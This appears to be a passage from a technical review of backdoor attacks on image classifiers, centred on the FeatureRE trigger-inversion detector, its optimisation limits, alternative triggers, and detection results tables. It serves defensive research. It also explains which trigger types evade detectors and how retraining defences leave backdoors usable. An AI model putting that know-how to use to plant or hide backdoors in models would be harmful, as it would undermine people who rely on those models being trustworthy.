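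Their other property, linearity, is more closely related to the geometry of features. They used Shapley values and triggered images to pick the top 3% of neurons in each layer, added random noise to the inputs of this group, and measured how well a linear formula predicted the changes in its outputs. A score of 1 means a perfect fit. Networks backdoored with BadNets, Blend, IAD and ISSBA scored at least 0.99, those with WaNet and the Instagram filter scored 0.82, and one with SIG scored 0.77. A clean network scored 0.47.

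Zhang and colleagues attribute the high scores to the size of the activations. The trigger drives these neurons to large positive values, which a ReLU passes on unchanged, so the group behaves like a linear function. Selecting neurons for their strong response makes this linear behaviour more likely, because small amounts of noise rarely push a large activation below zero. The clean network's much lower score suggests that selection does not fully explain the result. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the resulting hyperplane persists through clean training, but the proof relies on the measured scores, so it is partly a summary of the experiments.

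If the backdoor acts linearly, the boundary where it takes effect is a hyperplane in feature space. Linearity therefore supports a flat boundary, but not constancy or axis alignment. The backdoor in the earlier example, which depended on a₃ + a₄, is linear, yet no mask can isolate it.

### What simpler models predict

Models simple enough to solve exactly offer firmer reasons for separation. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which scores an image x by w · x, trained on clean data that do not vary at all along some direction u, so that u · x = 0 for every clean image. Adding any multiple of u to the weights changes no clean score:

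(w + cu) · x = w · x + c(u · x) = w · x

Training can therefore use this direction for the poisoned data without making the network worse at its ordinary task. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a linear model poisoned along such a direction behaves identically to a clean one on clean data.

Real data may vary at least a little in every direction. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) analyses that case. It models two classes as Gaussian clouds with the same spread, centred at μ and −μ. The attacker adds αv to some examples of one class and relabels them, where v is the trigger's direction and α its strength. The paper proves that, for classifiers trained with a squared loss, the attack is most effective when v is the direction in which the data vary least.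 Clean examples provide little information along that direction, so they do little to counteract the poisoned ones. The same pattern appeared in experiments with a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, with directions measured in pixel space.

This is the best theoretical reason to expect constancy. If clean images hardly vary along v, they all still have nearly the same value along v after the attacker adds αv to each. The feature pattern t would be close to constant for the same reason, provided the trigger shifts every image's features by the same amount.

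Flynn and colleagues also find that a stronger training trigger can leave a weaker trace. The classifier's weight along v is approximately

Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C are positive numbers that do not depend on α. The weight rises at first, peaks, and then falls towards zero, because strongly marked examples are so easy to classify that training needs only a small weight to handle them. A conspicuous trigger therefore need not produce a conspicuous direction in the network.

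However, their analysis assumes that the trigger is almost orthogonal to the difference between the classes. They justify this by noting that random directions in high-dimensional spaces are nearly orthogonal and that attackers don't normally design a patch to resemble a class. This reasoning is less convincing for IAD, whose trigger generator learns alongside the classifier and could learn to imitate the target class. The high overlap that Yang and colleagues measured for IAD would be consistent with this.

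In these linear models the classifier cannot learn new features. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, add one learned feature to a similar Gaussian model:

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

Here u is the direction the feature responds to, and β is the strength of the response. If u is at right angles to the trigger, training sets β to exactly zero, because the feature cannot help detect the trigger. To represent a network that has learned the trigger, they set u to the direction that overlaps most with the trigger, after adjusting for how much the data vary in each direction. When they instead let gradient descent choose u, the overlap reached 60% to 95% of its maximum.

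A dedicated detector for the trigger makes the attack easier. If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many examples, a linear model needs a trigger ten times stronger, whereas a model that learns a dedicated detector needs one only about three times stronger. The effect on clean accuracy is proportional to the square of the poisoned share, so it is tiny when few examples are poisoned. These are reasons to expect training to give the backdoor its own direction.

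That supports part of the independence assumption. It cannot support compactness, because the model has only one learned feature. It does not require constancy either, since the squared term keeps growing as the trigger gets stronger. In all of these exact models, the trigger adds the same change to every input. A warp changes the pixels of each image differently, so the results apply to WaNet only if the extractor first turns the warp into a nearly constant shift in the features, which is what FeatureRE assumes.

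Axis alignment has the least theoretical support. In the models of Flynn and colleagues and of Seddik and Seddik, the backdoor's direction depends on the trigger and on how the data vary, and it will usually be a mixture of coordinates. Rotating the coordinate system would also rotate the solution, so individual features have no special status in these models. Neither analysis includes the effect of a ReLU, which acts on each feature separately and may therefore lead a real network to store a backdoor in individual features.

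## How does FeatureRE search for the subspace?

FeatureRE searches for a feature mask m and a feature pattern t that make the head B predict a suspected target label, regardless of which clean image supplies the other features. If the search could choose m and t freely, it would succeed on clean networks too, because a feature that has passed through a ReLU has no upper limit, unlike a pixel value, which must lie between 0 and 255.

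ResNet-18's head computes each label's score as a weighted sum of features. Suppose one feature adds 0.02 points per unit to the suspected label's score and at most 0.01 to any other label's. Setting that feature to 10,000 gives the suspected label a lead of at least 100 points, enough to make the network choose it for any ordinary picture. Limiting the mask's size would not prevent this, because the mask contains only one feature. Nor does t have an obvious upper limit, because the scale of the features differs between networks.

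Wang and colleagues therefore train a trigger generator F, a neural network that turns a clean image into an altered one. They calculate t from the features of the altered images instead of searching for it directly, so a value like 10,000 can enter the pattern only if F makes images that produce it.

### The optimisation problem

For a candidate label y_t and a small set X of clean images, the search adjusts F and m to minimise

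L(B((1 − m) ⊙ a + m ⊙ t), y_t)

where a is the feature vector of a clean image and

t = mean(m ⊙ A(F(X)))

The solution also has to stay within three limits, which Wang and colleagues call τ1, τ2 and τ3:

‖F(X) − X‖ ≤ τ1 = 0.15

std(m ⊙ A(F(X))) ≤ τ2 = 0.25

‖m‖ ≤ τ3 = 5% of the features

The limit on image change, τ1, rests on the assumption that attackers want triggered images to look like the originals, rather than on geometry. It also stops F from turning every picture into a dog when the candidate label is "dog". The distance is the mean squared error after a standard rescaling of the pixels. For CIFAR-10, a distance of 0.15 corresponds to a typical change of about 20 brightness levels out of 255 across the whole image. A sine-wave trigger with an amplitude of 20 levels gives a distance of about 0.08. Because the error is an average, a small patch can change its own pixels much more.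 For example, shifting a 3 × 3 patch by 127 levels gives about 0.05.

The limit on spread, τ2, keeps the masked features nearly constant across the altered images. The pattern t is an average, so it describes these images well only if their masked features take similar values. RUSSS's code averages the spread over the masked features, so a few of them can vary a lot if the rest are steady.

The limit on mask size, τ3, enforces compactness, but it is looser than "5% of the features" sounds, because mask entries can be fractions during the search. If ‖m‖ is the sum of the entries, as in Neural Cleanse, 820 features at half strength count the same as 410 at full strength.

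FeatureRE's search needs no separate constraint for independence because the loss is low only if the pattern still produces the target label after the search inserts it into the features of clean images. Axis alignment needs no separate constraint either, since it is built into the mask.

### The algorithm

The algorithm takes one pair of labels at a time, a source class whose images the attacker would alter and a target label. For each pair it repeats these steps, up to 400 times:

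1. Sample a batch of clean images from the source class.
2. Run them through F and then A, calculate t from the results, and compute the loss. If the image change has reached τ1, add w1 times the change. If the spread has reached τ2, add w2 times the spread.
3. Adjust the weights of F to reduce this total, leaving the mask alone.
4. Compute the loss again. If the mask size has reached τ3, add w3 times the size.
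5. Adjust the mask to reduce this second total, leaving F alone.

The search alternates between updating F and updating the mask m because each depends on the other. F can learn to change only the features that m selects, and m should select features that F can change.

The algorithm also adjusts the penalty weights w1, w2 and w3 during the search, increasing the weight for a limit that the search keeps breaking. In RUSSS's code, for example, the weight on image change is 10 when the average change has been within its limit, and 20 when the average has been twice the limit.

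These penalties apply only when the search reaches a limit. Neural Cleanse penalizes all mask area, so it looks for the smallest trigger it can find. FeatureRE accepts any solution within the limits, so a mask covering 4% of the features is as good as one covering 1%.

Searching one source-target pair of classes at a time also weakens the independence requirement, because the pattern has to override only images from one source class. An all-to-all attack can meet this requirement with a different subspace for each pair, such as one for turning class 3 into class 4 and another for turning class 4 into class 5. The code is stricter because it mixes features from images of different classes.

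The code also adds a warm-up that is not in the published algorithm. For 100 passes through the clean images, it runs each altered image through the whole model, without the mask, and trains F to make the model predict the target label. The masked search therefore starts from a generator already trained to change the model's predictions.

### One step with numbers

In the earlier four-feature classifier, score(cat) = 2a₁ and score(target) = a₂ + 2a₄. Suppose the defender has three clear photographs of cats, each with features (3, 0, 0, 0), and the mask selects only a₄.

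Early in the search, F might produce altered images in which a₄ is 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. The pattern is their mean, 2. Inserting it into the features of a clean cat image gives (3, 0, 0, 2), so "cat" scores 6 and "target" scores 4. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e²), or about 2.13. Raising a₄ slightly would reduce the loss by about 1.76 per unit, so the algorithm adjusts F to raise a₄.

Later, the altered images might have a₄ values of 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 0.16, within the limit of 0.25. Inserting the mean gives (3, 0, 0, 5). "Cat" still scores 6, but "target" scores 10, and the loss has fallen to about 0.02. Raising a₄ further would reduce the loss by only about 0.04 per unit, so a stronger trigger would help little.

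The mask matters as well. If its entry for a₄ were only 0.5, inserting a value of 5 would raise a₄ from 0 to 2.5. "Target" would then score 5 and lose to "cat", so the algorithm would increase the entry. (The published formula for t already includes m, so taken literally it would apply a fractional mask twice. The code applies it once.)

The code also skips the averaging and inserts 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2 separately. This makes almost no difference when the values are close together, but when they are far apart the code's version is harder to satisfy, because each value has to work by itself.

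### When FeatureRE flags a model

At the end of the search, FeatureRE inserts the pattern into the features of the clean images and counts how often the head predicts the target label. It flags the pair of labels if this happens for more than 80% of the images, which means at least nine when the source class has ten. FeatureRE classifies the model as backdoored if it flags at least one pair.

This is a fixed threshold, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for a label that stands out from the others. A fixed threshold has an advantage against all-to-all attacks, in which every label is a target, so none necessarily stands out. But it gives a clean model more chances to be wrongly flagged as the number of labels grows. Suppose each pair in a clean model had a 0.1% chance of meeting the threshold by accident, independently of the rest. A network with 10 labels has 90 pairs, so it would have about a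 9% chance of being wrongly flagged. With 200 labels there are 39,800 pairs, and a false alarm would be almost certain.

The 80% refers to mixed feature vectors, which combine the pattern with features from clean images. Wang and colleagues' decision rule does not require the whole model to assign the target label to the images F alters. The two tests can disagree because F may change features outside the mask, and the mixing step discards those changes.

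For example, suppose the toy classifier has a third label, with score(dog) = 3a₃, and F's altered cats have the features (3, 0, 4, 5). The whole model gives each altered cat a score of 12 for "dog" and 10 for "target", so it predicts "dog". But the mask selects only a₄. Inserting a₄ = 5 into a clean cat's features gives (3, 0, 0, 5), for which the model predicts "target". The measured success rate is therefore 100%, although the model classifies none of the altered images as "target". FeatureRE could flag a clean model because of feature combinations that no image produces.

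Mixing can also prevent false alarms. An ordinary adversarial change often works partly by erasing the evidence for the correct label, as the earlier toy trigger did by setting the cat feature a₁ to 0. Mixing restores that evidence, so a change passes only if the masked features can change the label while the picture's other features are intact.

Requiring both tests would combine their strengths, because a working trigger should change the prediction on whole images and its masked features should carry over to other images. The warm-up in the code is a step toward this, but the later passes can undo what F learned during it.

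RUSSS's code also calculates a different overall score for each label. The score is the cosine similarity between the altered images' average features and those of the target class, minus the success rate, plus a penalty for any limit the search exceeded. Lower scores are more suspicious, and the default threshold is −0.75. A label with a 95% success rate and no exceeded limits would therefore need a similarity below 0.20 to be flagged. This test could miss a real backdoor that works through the target class's ordinary features.

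### Screening out natural patterns

A change that passes both tests may not come from an attacker. Clean networks also have universal adversarial patterns, which are single changes that push many images towards one label. To separate these from planted triggers, Wang and colleagues add a final check from *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022).

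The check compares what the reconstructed trigger changes with what ordinarily distinguishes the two classes. Suppose the suspected backdoor makes the network classify cats as birds. The check first finds the smallest set of features whose exchange between clean images of cats and birds also exchanges their predictions. It then does the same for clean images of cats and images of cats with the reconstructed trigger. If the two sets overlap heavily, the trigger probably works by adding bird features or removing cat features, and the check rejects it as natural. If they overlap little, the network is predicting "bird" from features that do not normally distinguish birds from cats.

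Liu and colleagues applied this check to the output of ABS, an earlier detector that looks for internal neurons that change the prediction when their activations are raised. On models from three rounds of the TrojAI competition, the check removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms and increased missed backdoors by 0% to 30%. Overall accuracy improved by 17 to 41 percentage points.

An attacker can exploit the check by using pieces of the target class as the trigger. When Liu and colleagues used part of a dog photograph to trigger the label "dog", their detector found all the backdoored models with the two smaller triggers but only half of those with the largest. The largest trigger barely counts as a backdoor, since it also fooled clean models on 70% of images. IAD and BppAttack are more worrying, because their triggered images resemble the target class inside the network even though a person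 would not see the target object in them. Wang and colleagues do not report how many suspected triggers the check dismissed, so it is unclear how much the check contributed to FeatureRE's results.

### Searching many labels

At a maximum of 400 passes for every pair of labels, a model with 10 labels has 90 pairs and could need 36,000 passes, while one with 200 labels could need nearly 16 million. To avoid most of this work, FeatureRE uses a scheduler from *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021).

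The name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Here each "arm" is a possible attack. A network with N labels has N arms for all-to-one attacks and N(N − 1) for attacks from one class to another, or N² in total.

The scheduler first gives every arm two short rounds of optimisation. It then repeatedly chooses one arm for another round, favouring those whose triggers are already small or are shrinking quickly. The choice is partly random, so an arm that starts badly can still get another round. The search stops when it finds a small enough trigger or runs out of time.

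A simpler method, which optimises a trigger for every label briefly and keeps only the best few, can discard the true target. Shen and colleagues show this on a TrojAI model with 14 labels. After ten steps, the true target's trigger was still larger than most of the others, so keeping the five smallest would have discarded it. Their scheduler can return to such a label once progress on the others stalls.

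But they designed the scheduler for small triggers and left colour filters out of their study. FeatureRE has no single measure of trigger size, since it limits image change, spread and mask size separately. Wang and colleagues don't explain what the scheduler uses instead of size to compare labels, so it's hard to judge how often the scheduler might abandon the right label.

Wang and colleagues report that FeatureRE took an average of 530.8 seconds (about 9 minutes) for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 8,934.5 seconds (about two and a half hours) on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, which has larger photographs. They used a machine with six graphics processors. Shen and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse needed more than 55 hours to check an ImageNet model for all-to-one backdoors, though the two groups used different models and equipment.

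The ImageNet time is about 45 seconds per target label, but only 0.22 seconds per pair of source and target classes. 400 passes on images of that size would take longer than 0.22 seconds, so the scan must have treated all source classes together or abandoned nearly all the pairs early. Either would make the search practical, but would also make a backdoor that affects only one source class easier to miss than the published loop over pairs suggests.

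### How sensitive the search is to its settings

Wang and colleagues tested how much the three limits matter by varying them one at a time on 20 clean models and 20 with IAD backdoors, all ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10. The table gives the results, with the default settings marked.

| Limit | Setting | Backdoored models found (of 20) | Clean models flagged (of 20) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
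| Image change (τ1) | 0.05 | 18 | 0 | 95% |
| | 0.15 (default) | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| | 0.35 | 20 | 3 | 93% |
| Spread (τ2) | 0.10 | 17 | 1 | 90% |
| | 0.25 (default) | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| | 0.50 | 19 | 2 | 93% |
| Mask size (τ3) | 3% | 17 | 0 | 93% |
| | 5% (default) | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| | 10% | 19 | 2 | 93% |

FeatureRE tends to miss more backdoors with tighter limits and to flag more clean models with looser ones. Accuracy never falls below 90%, and most of the differences are only one or two models out of 40.

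The results give some support to the idea that the exact limits are not critical, at least for this attack. They are weaker evidence about the assumptions behind the limits. Doubling the allowed spread did not detect any more backdoored models, so constancy was apparently not the reason the default settings missed one. But IAD generates its triggers with a neural network, which may suit FeatureRE's own generator, and a different type of trigger might need a different limit. The test also does not cover loosening all three limits at once, which could produce more false alarms than changing one alone.

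Anyone running RUSSS's code may also want to check its settings, because the defaults differ from the paper's. The code limits the mask to 3% of the features instead of 5%, and sets the limit on spread to 1, which is four times the paper's default and twice the largest value in the table. The example detection command keeps both defaults. The spread limits may not be directly comparable, because the code divides by the size of the mask and the published formula does not.

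The number of clean images matters more. Wang and colleagues tried between 1 and 100 per class and found that detection accuracy dropped significantly with fewer than ten. Above ten it stayed over 95%, and adding more helped little. They suggest that overfitting may explain the drop, which is plausible because F is a large network and can learn changes that work only on the few images it was trained on. The decision rule makes overfitting harder to notice, because the published algorithm measures success on the same clean images that it uses for the search. Holding some of them back for the final test would expose overfitting but leave fewer for training F.

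## How is the subspace turned back into an image trigger, and is it the attacker's?

The mask m and pattern t describe a change to the features, but using the backdoor requires submitting an image. The extractor A can't be inverted to find that image, because some feature vectors come from no image and others come from many.

A tiny extractor shows both problems. Suppose it takes the brightnesses p and q of two neighbouring pixels and computes the features max(0, p − q) and max(0, q − p). At least one of these is always zero, so no image gives 5 for both. But many pixel pairs give 5 for the first and 0 for the second, including (5, 0), (6, 1) and (105, 100).

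A rough count suggests that the same happens in real networks. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, which ResNet-18's extractor turns into 8,192 features. The feature vectors of all possible images therefore form a set of at most 3,072 dimensions in an 8,192-dimensional space, so almost no vector in that space comes from an image. However, a pattern that fixes 410 features puts only 410 conditions on the 3,072 colour values. If one image meets those conditions, a family of images with about 2,660 dimensions probably does too. The pattern alone therefore can't determine the trigger, and FeatureRE relies on the generator F and the limits on it to pick one.

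### What the generator can produce

F is a U-Net, a network that Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox designed in 2015 for outlining structures in medical images. The first half shrinks the image in stages, so that each number depends on a larger area. The second half enlarges the result to full size, while shortcut connections carry fine detail from the first half. Each output pixel can therefore depend on all three colours of many input pixels.

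F can produce the triggers that Neural Cleanse's formula could not describe. A single convolution can shift an image by half a pixel or apply a sepia tone. F can also add a different pattern to every image, like the generators in IAD and ISSBA. WaNet's warp is harder to reproduce because the displacement varies across the image, whereas a convolution applies the same weights everywhere. F would have to infer each pixel's position, for example from the image borders.

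Wang and colleagues chose a neural network because large enough networks can approximate almost any function, according to a theorem they cite. The theorem does not guarantee that training on 100 images will find the function the attacker used.

The limit on image change rules out some triggers that F could otherwise produce. The fading filter from earlier, which replaces each value v with 0.8v + 20, changes a typical CIFAR-10 image by roughly 15 brightness levels, which is within the limit of about 20. A filter twice as strong, 0.6v + 40, changes it by roughly 30 levels and exceeds the limit, although people would still recognise the picture. If the attacker used the stronger filter, F would have to produce a different change with a similar effect on the features.

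In practice, IAD's trigger could well distort images too much to fall within F's limit. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, measured how much several triggers distort CIFAR-10 images, using a similarity scale on which identical images score 1. Images with WaNet's trigger scored 0.94, and those with the paper's version of IAD's trigger scored only 0.01.

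### Why F and the mask have to be learned together

FeatureRE's alternating updates to the mask and F are meant to avoid two problems. A defender who chose the mask first would have no triggered images to guide the choice, and might pick features that no small change to an image can control. Training F first could produce an F that changes the prediction by altering thousands of features slightly, which no 5% mask could capture.

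Wang and colleagues say that this joint search makes the trigger semantically meaningful. More precisely, it ties the pattern to features that actual images produce. The match is not quite exact because t is an average. In the two-pixel extractor, one image might have the features (5, 0) and another (0, 5), but no image can produce their average, (2.5, 2.5). The limit on spread reduces this problem.

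### How close are the reconstructions to the real trigger?

Wang and colleagues visually compared the reconstructed triggers with the real ones for ResNet-18 models with three kinds of backdoor: an Instagram filter, Blend and SIG. For nine random images, they showed the clean image, the image with the real trigger and the image altered by F, along with the features of each. They concluded that the reconstructed trigger is close to the real one in feature space, but did not claim that the pixels match.

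Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, found a clear mismatch for IAD. They plotted images using t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a page so that close neighbours stay close. The images produced by FeatureRE and those produced by UNICORN both lie apart from the images with the real trigger.

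Both findings can be true. The filter, Blend and SIG each apply one fixed rule to every picture, whereas IAD's generator makes a new pattern for each one. FeatureRE also constrains only the features in its mask, so F's images could match the real ones on those features and differ on the other 95%.

Nine pictured examples without a measured distance can't show how close the match is in general. In a t-SNE plot, the gaps between groups don't reliably show how far apart they are, and even a small, consistent difference can separate two groups.

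Xu, Huang and colleagues also took measurements, which are harder to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' pictures. For each attack, they trained ten CIFAR-10 models with different target labels and ran each inversion method five times on every model. They gave the methods about 2,500 clean images, 25 times as many as in FeatureRE's standard test. The table compares FeatureRE with Neural Cleanse. "Distance" is how far the reconstructed triggered images are from the real ones in feature space. "Target found" is the share of runs in which the model most often assigned the reconstructed images to the attacker's target label.

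| Attack | FeatureRE: distance | Neural Cleanse: distance | FeatureRE: target found | Neural Cleanse: target found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 22.52 | 8.20 | 82% | 100% |
| Blend | 33.10 | 6.49 | 92% | 100% |
| Label-consistent | 0.24 | 0.09 | 88% | 100% |
| WaNet | 0.85 | 0.41 | 18% | 16% |
| IAD | 0.13 | 0.09 | 22% | 18% |
| BppAttack | 11.79 | 11.75 | 16% | 16% |

The distances are comparable only within a row, because the scale of the features differs between networks. Neural Cleanse came closer to the real features than FeatureRE in every row, even though it can represent only a fixed patch. For Blend, one of the attacks Wang and colleagues illustrate, FeatureRE had the largest distance of the six methods tested. However, Xu, Huang and colleagues mixed in random noise at 10% opacity, and Wang and colleagues may have used a different Blend trigger.

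Distance between feature vectors is a poor guide to whether a trigger works, because it weights all features equally and the head does not. In the two-label toy classifier, a triggered cat has the features (3, 0, 0, 5). The vector (3, 0, 4, 5) is 4 units away but still gives "target", because the head does not use a₃. The vector (3, 0, 0, 2) is 3 units away, but the head predicts "cat".

The "target found" columns are therefore more informative. For WaNet, IAD and BppAttack, FeatureRE's images led to the true target in 16% to 22% of runs, compared with 10% for guessing. The search may have found the wrong label, or F's images may not work when they pass through the whole model. FeatureRE can still flag such a model, because its test pastes the masked features into clean features. But in most of these runs, F had not produced a working version of the attacker's trigger.

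### One backdoor, many triggers

Even a reconstruction that activates the backdoor every time may not be the attacker's trigger. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, planted a 3 × 3 patch in a CIFAR-10 model and repeatedly searched for the trigger from different random starts. They found a continuous range of patterns that activated the backdoor, and many worked better than the original. One model with a chequered trigger also responded to the same pattern with black and white swapped, and to some patterns between the two.

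These patterns might have been ordinary adversarial patches, which can fool clean networks too. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) tested this in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* by asking people to look for suspicious patterns in images altered to fool a model, and to build new triggers from them. On models from TrojAI's practice round, the new triggers worked on 97% of images when the model had a backdoor but only 6% when it was clean. This is good evidence that the triggers depended on the backdoor, although the study covered only patches.

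These extra triggers may arise because a network trained on poisoned data can generalise beyond the exact pattern. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that backdoors written directly into a network's weights did not respond to triggers the attacker did not intend. Alternative triggers are therefore probably common, but not inevitable for every kind of backdoor.

### The backdoor direction

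Abad and colleagues explain alternative triggers through a direction in feature space. They compute the average features of clean images, μ_clean, and of the same images with the real trigger, μ_trig. The backdoor direction is the difference between them, scaled to length 1:

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

In the toy classifier, clean cats have the features (3, 0, 0, 0) and triggered cats (3, 0, 0, 5), so d is (0, 0, 0, 1). Unlike a mask, a direction can also run between the axes. In the example where the backdoor acts through the sum a₃ + a₄, the average change was 3 in a₃ and 2 in a₄, so the direction is about (0.83, 0.55) in those two features. Computing d requires images with the real trigger, so it is useful for studying known backdoors, but a defender could not use it to find an unknown one.

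To test whether d captures the backdoor, Abad and colleagues took the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images from a BadNets model and moved them along d. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the distance that the real trigger moves the features, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. For this patch, a single shared direction was enough to activate the backdoor. The test edited feature vectors directly, so it doesn't show which images could produce them.

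Their argument that alternative triggers exist goes as follows:

1. The trigger moves each image's features by a slightly different amount, but most of these shifts have a large component along d.
2. The last layer is linear, and the target label's weights also have a large component along d. A shift along d therefore raises the target's score much more than the other scores.
3. Any other change to an image that causes a similar shift will also favour the target.
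4. The network compresses images into fewer numbers, so many different changes to an image can cause the same shift.

They also assume that the trigger is robust, meaning that it still works after most small disturbances, such as image compression. This guarantees only trivial alternatives, like the original patch with a little noise added. The existence of triggers that look quite different depends on step 4, which is plausible because Abad and colleagues' networks reduce 3,072 colour values to 512 features. But having many possible images does not guarantee that any of them is a small change to a given photograph. Abad and colleagues call the result a theoretical proof, although this last step is closer to an interpretation.

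They define the backdoor region as the set of all feature vectors that the head assigns to the target label. That set includes the features of ordinary target-class photographs, and clean networks have such a region for every label. Reaching the region therefore doesn't prove that an image has used the backdoor.

### Do the alternatives survive a defence?

Abad and colleagues searched for alternatives by adjusting each image to raise the target's score and move the features along d, within a limit on how much any pixel could change. They tested BadNets, Blend, WaNet and IAD backdoors in ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs. Before any defence was applied, the search succeeded on 63% to 100% of images.

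They then applied two defences to the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 models. BAN, by Xu, Liu and colleagues, retrains the network while disturbing its neurons in the way most likely to expose a backdoor. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) retrains it to imitate the internal responses of a clean network. After BAN, the original triggers worked on 9% to 21% of images and the alternatives on 74% to 87%. After NAD, the original triggers worked on 8% to 10% and the alternatives on 63% to 85%.

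These rates are high, but lower than the "over 90%" that Abad and colleagues give in their introduction. They did find rates above 90% in another experiment, where they retrained models on images that carried an alternative trigger but had the correct labels. In the CIFAR-10 BadNets model with ResNet-18, for example, new alternatives worked on 97% of images, but the retraining had failed to suppress even the trigger it used, which still worked on 98%. When they retrained on the original trigger instead, its success rate fell close to chance, except for IAD, and they report that the alternatives often remained highly effective.

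### Are they just adversarial examples?

Even networks without a backdoor are usually easy to fool with small changes tailored to each image, so a high success rate doesn't by itself show that the backdoor was used. Abad and colleagues point out that changes to a cat image could make the network classify it as "dog" through the backdoor or through ordinary dog features, so they reward movement along d to favour the backdoor.

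The reward increases movement along d, as designed, but the altered image might also acquire dog features, and those might be what changes the prediction. A more direct test would cancel the movement along d and check whether the original label returns.

The reward also did not make the search more successful. Abad and colleagues ran a standard targeted attack, which only raises the target's score, on the ResNet-18 models. With the same limit of 32 brightness levels per pixel, this attack did at least as well as the guided search in all 12 combinations of dataset and backdoor. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, both succeeded on more than 99% of images.

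Comparing WaNet with IAD also raises doubts about whether the alternative triggers work only through the backdoor. If they did, one might expect them to do best where the backdoor was strongest. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 model with WaNet, the attacker's trigger worked on only 60% of images, while the alternatives worked on all of them. On TinyImageNet, IAD's trigger worked on 96% and the alternatives on 63%.

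Abad and colleagues did not run the same targeted attack on clean networks, which would have been the most useful additional comparison. They did test the original triggers on clean networks, where success rates were close to chance, but this only confirms that those networks had not learned the triggers. They also fitted each alternative trigger to a single image, whereas a trigger normally works on many. They leave the search for alternatives that work across images to future work, and say these would be the strongest evidence of a stable backdoor region.

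Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) do include clean networks in their comparison in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*. They measured how the neurons most affected by the trigger respond to triggered images, on a scale where a clean network scores 0 and the original backdoored network scores 1. Networks repaired with several defences still scored high, even when the original trigger almost never worked. This supports Abad and colleagues' claim that defences can leave much of a backdoor in place, although similar activations do not prove that those neurons can still control the prediction.

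### When does a defender need the real trigger?

Any trigger that works on backdoored models and rarely on clean ones is enough to flag a suspicious model, even if it isn't the attacker's. In Sun and colleagues' study, five people who knew basic machine learning but were new to backdoors used the method to judge 50 models each. They classified 89% correctly, although the triggers they built were not copies of the attacker's.

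Removing a backdoor by retraining is more sensitive to the choice of trigger. Qiao and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 models on images that carried a reconstructed trigger and the correct label. The original trigger still worked on 2.4% to 51.4% of images after retraining with a single reconstruction, but on only 1.2% to 5.9% after retraining with many triggers sampled from the range they had found. A defender can therefore make up for not knowing the exact trigger by retraining on enough alternatives, though Qiao and colleagues assumed that the defender knew the patch's size. FeatureRE's own removal method changes the masked features directly, so it depends more on finding the right features than on reconstructing the right trigger image.

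Filtering inputs requires a closer match, because the filter has to recognise or undo the trigger the attacker submits. A filter trained on an alternative trigger could miss the real one entirely. Xu, Huang and colleagues reconstructed triggers whose features were closer to the real ones than FeatureRE's were for all six attacks, then trained a network to reverse the reconstructed triggers. Cleaning CIFAR-10 images with this network before classification reduced attack success to 1–4%. They also flagged any image whose label changed after cleaning. This caught 89–99% of triggered images, and about 7–8% of the flagged images were false alarms.

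Forensic work has the strictest requirement because it needs the trigger as it appears in the image. An investigator may want to find the poisoned images in a training set, link two models to the same attacker, or warn people which sticker or photo filter sets off the backdoor. Even a perfect match in the features would leave many candidate image triggers.

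## How well does FeatureRE detect and remove backdoors?

FeatureRE lets a defender reject or repair a model without knowing the attacker's exact trigger, if it flags the right models and finds the right features. Wang and colleagues report that it detected backdoors with an average accuracy of 93%, and that their removal method cut the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26%. Xu and colleagues later retested FeatureRE on models they had trained for their paper on BAN, and got much more uneven results.

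### The original detection tests

Wang and colleagues compared FeatureRE with four other detectors that use trigger inversion: ABS, DeepInspect, TABOR and K-arm, the source of FeatureRE's scheduler. DeepInspect trains a network to generate candidate triggers, and TABOR adds more penalties to Neural Cleanse's search. All of them had ten clean images per class. The table covers ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. For each attack, it shows how many of the 20 backdoored models each detector found. The last row shows how many of 20 clean models each detector wrongly flagged.

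| Attack | ABS | DeepInspect | K-arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Instagram filter | 13 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| WaNet | 11 | 11 | 9 | 18 |
| IAD | 3 | 4 | 2 | 19 |
| Clean models flagged | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

All four methods detected nearly every BadNets model, whose trigger was a 3 × 3 yellow patch. On each of the other three attacks, FeatureRE detected at least 18 of the 20 models, while the other methods detected between 0 and 13. TABOR's accuracy on those three attacks was 50% to 53%.

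Half the models in each test were clean, so a detector that never flagged anything would still be 50% accurate. K-arm scored 73% on WaNet despite missing 11 of the 20 backdoored models. FeatureRE scored 98% on BadNets, 93% on the filter, 93% on WaNet and 95% on IAD. The overall average of 93% also includes two smaller WaNet tests, on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, where FeatureRE found 17 of 20 backdoored models and flagged one of 20 clean ones.

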